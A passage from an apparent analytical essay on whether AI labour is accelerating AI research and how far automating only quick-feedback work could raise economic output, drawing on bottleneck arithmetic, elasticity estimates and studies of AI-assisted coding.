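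Loss is also an incomplete measure of progress. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve and pointed out that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader capability indices don't show the same break as OpenAI's loss. METR tentatively attributes the mismatch to differences in how well models use additional output. Mowshowitz mentions, but doubts, a worry that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of measurement, though OpenAI acknowledges that it tested the models on a small amount of text.

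Better evidence about AI labour comes from Anthropic, which gave METR access to internal information. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR thought AI had probably driven much of the acceleration in Anthropic's benchmark progress but presented no decisive evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't judge this for themselves. It adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

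Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much extra labour it would take to double the pace of progress. Epoch AI estimated that larger training runs add 0.56 orders of magnitude a year to effective compute and better algorithms add 0.48, a total of 1.04. If training runs grew no faster, doubling that total to 2.08 would require 1.52 from algorithms, about three times as much as before. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

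Cotra then assumes that labour and experiment compute are equally important and that σ is 1. With compute unchanged, making research two to three times as productive takes four to nine times as much labour. Easy ideas also run out faster when research speeds up, so Cotra raises the estimate of the increase so far to roughly tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally reported a 12-fold gain, but people are often poor judges of their own productivity.

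If this account is right, ten times as much labour gives about twice as much overall progress, so experiments are slowing research down a great deal without stopping it from accelerating. The result would also be hard to reconcile with very strong complements. With σ at 0.5 and equal starting weights, even unlimited labour could only double research effort, which is the bottom of Cotra's range. But this reasoning can't confirm that AI labour caused the acceleration, because the tenfold estimate assumes that it did.

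*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that a pseudonymous writer began in 2024, suggests that Anthropic's progress may have sped up because of reinforcement learning rather than AI labour. OpenAI's progress on a broad capability index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it began using large-scale reinforcement learning to train models to reason. Nobody credited that to AI labour, because agents weren't yet good enough. Anthropic's progress also roughly doubled in speed, but not until late 2025, so the company may have got the same benefit a year later.

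AI labour therefore probably explains some of the progress in 2026, and a larger share of it late in the year than at the start. The published figures don't allow a more precise estimate. For OpenAI, it would help to know how much compute went into each model and what loss the company's older methods would have reached with the same compute.

### What if a laboratory delays its largest run?

Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, as Parekh (2026) reports in *AI*. The AI Futures Project estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

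If progress had to wait for that training run, delaying the run by 42 days would delay progress by about 42 days. An estimate of two to three days, or about 6% of that, makes sense only if most progress doesn't depend on when a particular run starts. Anthropic's researchers and agents can continue with smaller experiments, perhaps using some of the compute reserved for the large run, and pretraining can then include whatever they discover in the meantime. Other companies don't have to wait either.

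The AI Futures Project's model treats compute for experiments as limited, but postponing one large run doesn't reduce that compute. If Whitfill and Wu's second estimate is closer to the truth, the effect of the delay could be much larger, because a full-size run would be one of the few experiments that can show which ideas work at the frontier, and researchers would have to wait six more weeks for the results.

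Restricting the use of new AI models in research has a larger effect in the AI Futures Project's model. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) calculated that making companies wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for AI research would delay superintelligence by 37 days, and that a 60-day wait would delay it by 126. The delay is longer than the wait, presumably because the rule applies to every new model, but it is still modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

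These figures aren't directly comparable with the estimate of two to three days, which covers a single delay at one company and uses a different milestone. They also follow from the model's assumptions about what limits research, so we can't use them to test those assumptions. Anthropic could get some evidence by measuring whether its algorithms improved as quickly during the six-week delay as they had before.

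## Would automating only quick-feedback work transform the economy?

AI research is a tiny part of the economy. Most people work in places like shops, hospitals, offices and factories, and AI could change these a great deal even if nobody ever automated AI research. But if AI can learn only work with quick feedback, people will still have to do the rest, and the effect on the economy will depend on how much that remaining work limits total output.

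### Cotra's 5%

In 2020 Cotra thought that models trained on short horizons, using methods similar to those of the time, could automate or greatly speed up more than 5% of the work people do. She guessed this was true whether one measured work by hours, wages or value added.

One of Cotra's examples was customer service. A developer would train a language model on general text, then on call transcripts until it could predict what a human representative would say next. The model would then answer real calls, with a person ready to step in, and improve with ratings from customers and supervisors. For routine code, the developer could reward a model when its program ran without errors and passed its tests. Cotra also listed telemarketing, booking appointments, research assistance such as finding citations and summarising papers, and fiddly factory work such as tying knots. All of these jobs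 consist of short, fairly repetitive tasks, and a developer can collect examples of them or build a practice environment.

Automating only quick-feedback work would be valuable, but far from transformative. If everyone whose work AI took over found an equally productive job, the economy would have about 5% more labour for everything else. Output would rise by only roughly 3%, because it also depends on buildings and machines. The world economy normally grows by about that much in a year, and the gain would come only once. Cotra's definition of transformative would have required a model trained in 2020 to speed up growth enough for the economy to double by about 2024.

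Her 5% was a minimum, and it now looks low. Agents that learned mostly from quick feedback can complete software projects that would take people weeks. But automating a much larger share of work would still raise output only up to a limit.

### The arithmetic of a bottleneck

Suppose a surveyor spends ten days on each job. Six days go on calculations, drawings and reports, where mistakes show up within hours, and four go on site visits and negotiations. If AI does the first part instantly, each job takes four days, so the surveyor can complete 10 / 4 = 2.5 times as many jobs. Better software can't raise that figure unless it also helps with the visits and negotiations.

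Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If a share s of the work becomes k times as fast and the rest stays the same, the overall speed-up is

1 / (1 − s + s / k)

If AI can do 60% of the work, making that part ten times as fast gives an overall speed-up of 2.2, and making it infinitely fast gives 2.5. Extending AI to more of the work helps much more. The maximum speed-up is 5 if AI can do 80% of the work and 10 if it can do 90%.

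The limit therefore depends on how much of the work humans must do, which nobody knows. *AI's most important number has never been measured* points out that the published estimates come from studies of how people currently spend their time, not of the minimum human time the work requires. The surveyor may spend four days on visits and negotiations only because nobody has had a reason to do them differently.

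### Weak links

Economists call an essential task a "weak link" when it limits the output of everything around it. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) traces the idea partly to the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 because a rubber seal called an O-ring failed in cold weather. The shuttle would have been lost even if every other part had been perfect.

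Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this reasoning to AI in 2019. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) develops the argument further and reports their finding that bottlenecks can hold growth back, but that growth can explode if AI fully automates both the production of goods and the search for new ideas.

The strength of a weak link depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution, in this case between different tasks. Jones and Tonetti ask what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of the economy's costs. If the output of all the other tasks stays the same and σ is below 1, total output is multiplied by

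(1 / (1 − s))<sup>σ / (1 − σ)</sup>

The surveyor did better than this when σ was zero, by spending the time saved on more visits and negotiations. The same can happen in a whole economy. If labour is the only input and everyone moves into the remaining work, the output of that work also rises by a factor of 1 / (1 − s), and the exponent becomes 1 / (1 − σ). The table below shows both cases when AI automates 60% of the work.

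| σ | Output if the displaced workers do nothing else | Output if they all move to the remaining work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 3.7 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| 0.75 | 16 | 39 |
| 1 or more | No limit | No limit |

The 2.5-fold limit is therefore correct only if quick work can't replace slow work at all and everyone can change jobs. Many people can't easily change jobs (a customer service agent can't become a surgeon in a few months), so for some years the result would be somewhere between the figures in the two columns.

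Jones and Tonetti use a σ of 0.3 in their main calculations. Software accounts for about 2% of US GDP, and at that σ, making it infinitely productive would raise GDP by less than 1%. Automating half of all labour, their rough stand-in for everything a remote worker can do, would raise GDP by about 19%. If σ were 0.75, automating that half would more than triple GDP. Nobody has measured σ for slow-feedback work in particular.

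### A jump in output or faster growth?

Even a large gain from automating a fixed set of tasks eventually stops, though it could look like a transformation for a while. A tenfold acceleration in world growth would mean about 30% a year, which would raise output 2.5-fold in three and a half years. If companies automated 60% of the world's work in that time, growth would meet Cotra's definition for about that long and then slow down.

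To keep growth high, companies have to keep automating new kinds of work. Jones and Tonetti estimate what would have happened if US businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, while the machines they already used kept improving. At least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital) up to 2023 would not have happened. If AI could only ever do quick-feedback work, the economy would eventually be in a similar position, with excellent machines doing some tasks and slowly improving people doing the rest.

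The 87% figure is not very precise, because it falls to 57% if σ is 0.1 and because Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to estimate which tasks businesses had automated and when. But the result fits a broader pattern. US income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, even as electrification, antibiotics and the internet arrived. Conversable Economist also quotes Jones as saying that a desktop computer is about 100 million times as powerful as the best computers of the early 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive.

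Jones and Tonetti also simulate future economic growth. If machines improve at the rate they have across private business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. It then explodes before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to a low rate, because people improve at those tasks by only about 0.5% a year.

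The simulations don't distinguish between quick and slow feedback, so they can't show which tasks will be automated last. One plausible candidate, from Jones (2026) in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, is deciding which calculation to do and which hypothesis to test. People still have to do this, even though computers can calculate at great speed.

Other forecasters expect much faster growth because they think companies will soon automate the weak links too. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, mainly because its author expects automation earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the wider disagreement to economists' view that bottlenecks seriously constrain growth. If so, the two sides could agree about what AI can do today and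 still make very different forecasts.

### Reorganising work to avoid slow decisions

Companies can sometimes avoid a slow decision rather than get better at making it. The furniture company considering a second factory could instead rent space in other workshops by the month. It would pay more for each table, but it would soon see whether the extra tables sold, and it could stop if they didn't. This would replace one risky decision, whose results take three years to appear, with a series of small ones with quick feedback, which an AI manager could learn to make.

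This works less well when the slow part is the product itself. Renting a new medicine for a month wouldn't show whether it prevents dementia. Even if AI made entertainment abundant and free, people would still need food and houses, and Conversable Economist points out that AI can't create more land or natural resources.

Reorganisation also takes time. Factories didn't finish switching to electric power until the 1940s, about 60 years after the first power stations, according to Rinehart's (2026) testimony to the US Senate's banking committee. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found that the information technology bought between the 1970s and 1990s raised productivity only where companies changed how people worked. The share of work that depends on slow feedback may therefore fall a long way eventually, but current habits could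 keep it high for years after AI makes a better arrangement possible.

### Two routes to transformation

AI could transform the economy by a direct or an indirect route. In the direct route, companies automate quick-feedback work everywhere, from accounting to warehousing, and people concentrate on the rest. In the indirect route, AI companies first automate their own research, which produces systems that are much better at learning from a few cases. Those systems then take over the slow-feedback work as well.

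Suppose that 60% of work has quick feedback, 30% depends on judgement that people learn slowly, and 10% is waiting or physical work that no AI can speed up. If quick work can't replace the rest, the direct route of automating only quick work raises output at most 2.5-fold. The indirect route could raise it tenfold, because only the last 10% would remain. But the direct route raises output immediately, while the indirect route adds little until the research succeeds.

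The routes can also support each other, since revenue from ordinary work can pay for AI research. Jones and Tonetti include a similar cycle in their simulations, in which automation raises output, the extra output funds more research, and the research makes more automation possible.

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that automating work across the economy will matter more than automating research and development (R&D). They accept that a technology that automated all R&D and did nothing else would add at least a few percentage points to annual growth. But they think the same technology would create more value in the rest of the economy. They also expect that limited compute will slow automated AI research, and that AI will be able to do most ordinary jobs before it can do all of a researcher's job.

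*Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that the view it addresses goes against the usual story of an intelligence explosion followed by an industrial one.

### How much growth comes from research?

US labour productivity has grown by about 1.9% a year since 1988. Erdil and Barnett attribute about 0.2 percentage points of this to private R&D and a similar amount to public R&D, together about 20% of the growth. About half of the growth came from investment in buildings and equipment, and much of the rest from things like better management and practice on the job.

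They also compare the elasticities of output with respect to labour and R&D. In the US, 1% more labour raises output by about 0.6%, and they put the effect of 1% more R&D at about a fifth of that, or 0.12%. Doubling all labour would therefore raise output by a factor of 2<sup>0.6</sup> = 1.52, and doubling R&D by only 2<sup>0.12</sup> = 1.09. If all growth in total factor productivity came from R&D, the R&D elasticity would be about 0.3, still half that of labour.

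This comparison is fair for total value, but it doesn't show where the next AI worker would be most useful. By Erdil and Barnett's figures, the economy spends about 20 times as much on all labour as on R&D labour. Doubling all labour would therefore take roughly 20 times as many AI workers as doubling the number of researchers. If all those workers went into R&D instead, R&D labour would rise to 21 times its current level. Output would rise by a factor of 1.44 (21<sup>0.12</sup>) with the lower elasticity and 2.5 (21<sup>0.3</sup>) with the higher one, compared with 1.52 from doubling labour everywhere.

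That calculation rests on assumptions that favour research, since researchers also need laboratories, their discoveries take years to reach the economy, and nobody has observed a 21-fold increase in R&D labour. But it makes the advantage of broad automation look much smaller than the elasticities alone suggest.

Erdil and Barnett add that companies have less reason to use AI for R&D because other companies copy their research, leaving them with little of its value. This is a good argument about research in general, but it is weaker for AI companies, which can use a better training method in their own next model before anyone else knows about it.

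### Does the indirect route need an explosion?

Erdil and Barnett argue that compute will limit AI research, borrowing an elasticity of 0.7 between labour and capital from US manufacturing. They say that with complementarity this strong, a software-only explosion would fizzle out before efficiency had improved tenfold. If labour and compute start out equally important, a σ of 0.7 in the previous section's formula for research effort means that unlimited labour can raise effort only about fivefold.

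Manufacturing may be a poor guide, and the direct estimates for AI companies range from about zero to more than 2. But the indirect route may not need an explosion. Researchers might need ten more years to build systems that learn well from a few slow results. If so, and if progress is proportional to effort, five times the effort would shorten this to two years. The limit on compute would matter more if those systems were 50 years of research away.

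Erdil and Barnett also argue that researchers have used specialised programs and laboratory equipment to automate parts of their work for decades without a dramatic acceleration. That was reasonable evidence when they wrote. The acceleration in AI research during 2026 weakens it, although nobody can say precisely how much of that acceleration came from AI labour.

Erdil and Barnett base their claim about researchers' jobs on a US government database of the tasks in each occupation. They judged that only six of 14 tasks it lists for medical scientists required only abstract reasoning, and that just one of those six was among the five most important. Medical scientists also handle toxic materials, prepare tissue samples and operate microscopes. An AI system that could do all this could probably do many ordinary jobs too.

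AI researchers do nearly all their work on computers and don't prepare tissue samples. This part of the argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that AI will automate medicine before office work, but it applies much less to AI research. The harder parts of AI research to automate are choosing problems and judging expensive experiments, which Erdil and Barnett might count among the "long-context" abilities they think AI will master late.

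Erdil and Barnett expect the direct route to bring growth perhaps ten times as fast as today's, but from AI that can do nearly all human labour, including management and other work with slow feedback. If AI learned only work with quick feedback, the weak links would also limit growth from broad automation. Erdil and Barnett think that more compute will steadily extend what AI can do. If they are right, the direct route doesn't depend on automated research, but it still needs AI to learn slow-feedback work.

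### More code, fewer extra products

Software is a good place to look for bottlenecks because programmers adopted AI early and their tools record each stage of the work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who began using an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from programs that complete a line of code to agents that work alone.

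| Stage of the work | Activity compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code written | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between AI's output and the human work that follows it, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use. In most of the four large app marketplaces they studied, the number of new apps had grown since mid-2025, but total use of apps in their first three months hadn't risen in any of the four.

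This is good evidence that later stages limit the gain from faster coding, but it doesn't show that slow feedback is the cause. Reviewing code takes hours or days, and a reviewer often finds out soon whether the program works. Counting releases may also understate the gain, because a team that releases a new version every month can put twice as much into each one. The app data are more relevant to slow feedback, because developers can find out whether people want an app only after building it. But Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the new apps are bad or users haven't found them yet.

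The study has other limits. It measures quality only indirectly, it leaves out most software that companies write for their own use, and the developers chose when to adopt AI.

### One company doubles its output

He et al. followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief told them in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of pull requests each completed per month. Output rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI and kept growing with practice. The company almost reached its target in April 2026, the tenth month. Extra working days account for at most a fifth of the increase, and the additional pull requests were larger than earlier ones.

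The share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise. But each reviewer handled about twice as many changes, and reviewers increasingly approved them without comment. Automated review soon covered more of the code than human review did. The company therefore got past one bottleneck, code review, by automating it, as people who doubt the importance of weak links would expect.

The steady reversal rate shows that the extra code wasn't obviously broken, but not that the new features were worth building or that the code will be easy to change in five years. Those outcomes take longer to appear, and the data end in the month the company approached its target. Gains were also small in the company's older code, where a change can depend on decisions made a decade ago.

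This company was unusually keen on AI and put no limit on its use, so He and colleagues think the effects are closer to an upper bound than to an average. Because the company didn't assign the tools at random, they can't say exactly how much of the increase AI caused. Their result fits the GitHub study better than the headline figures suggest, because both found that pull requests roughly doubled. However, He and colleagues didn't measure how much more the company released or sold.

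### Small effects on US GDP

Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy to estimate how much the boom in data centres has raised GDP. Building them has added only about 0.3%, because companies import most of the equipment. Including the effect of the rise in share prices that accompanied the boom brings the estimate to about 0.6%.

These figures measure the effects of spending, so they provide almost no evidence about slow feedback. Building a data centre raises demand for electricians and concrete whether or not its models can ever run a company. Furman left productivity gains out of the simulation and describes the signs of them so far as "debatable and not large".

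In July, Furman told the Chinese business news outlet Yicai that AI might have added about half a percentage point in total to US productivity growth since 2019. He expected labour productivity growth to rise from 1.5% to about 2.5% a year, not to the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley imagine. He guessed that perhaps a tenth of companies had worked out how to get large gains from AI, while most had not yet used it on a large scale. Federal Reserve staff also found, in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), that most companies used AI little or not at all and that its effect on productivity appeared small.

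AI is used so little that national figures would look much the same whether or not slow feedback will eventually limit the gains. Companies that have used AI heavily for several years would be a better test. If slow feedback is the main limit, they should keep getting faster at coding, support and accounting, while their choices of products and investments improve little. If the main limit is the time it takes to reorganise, their profits should catch up with their output as they change how they work.
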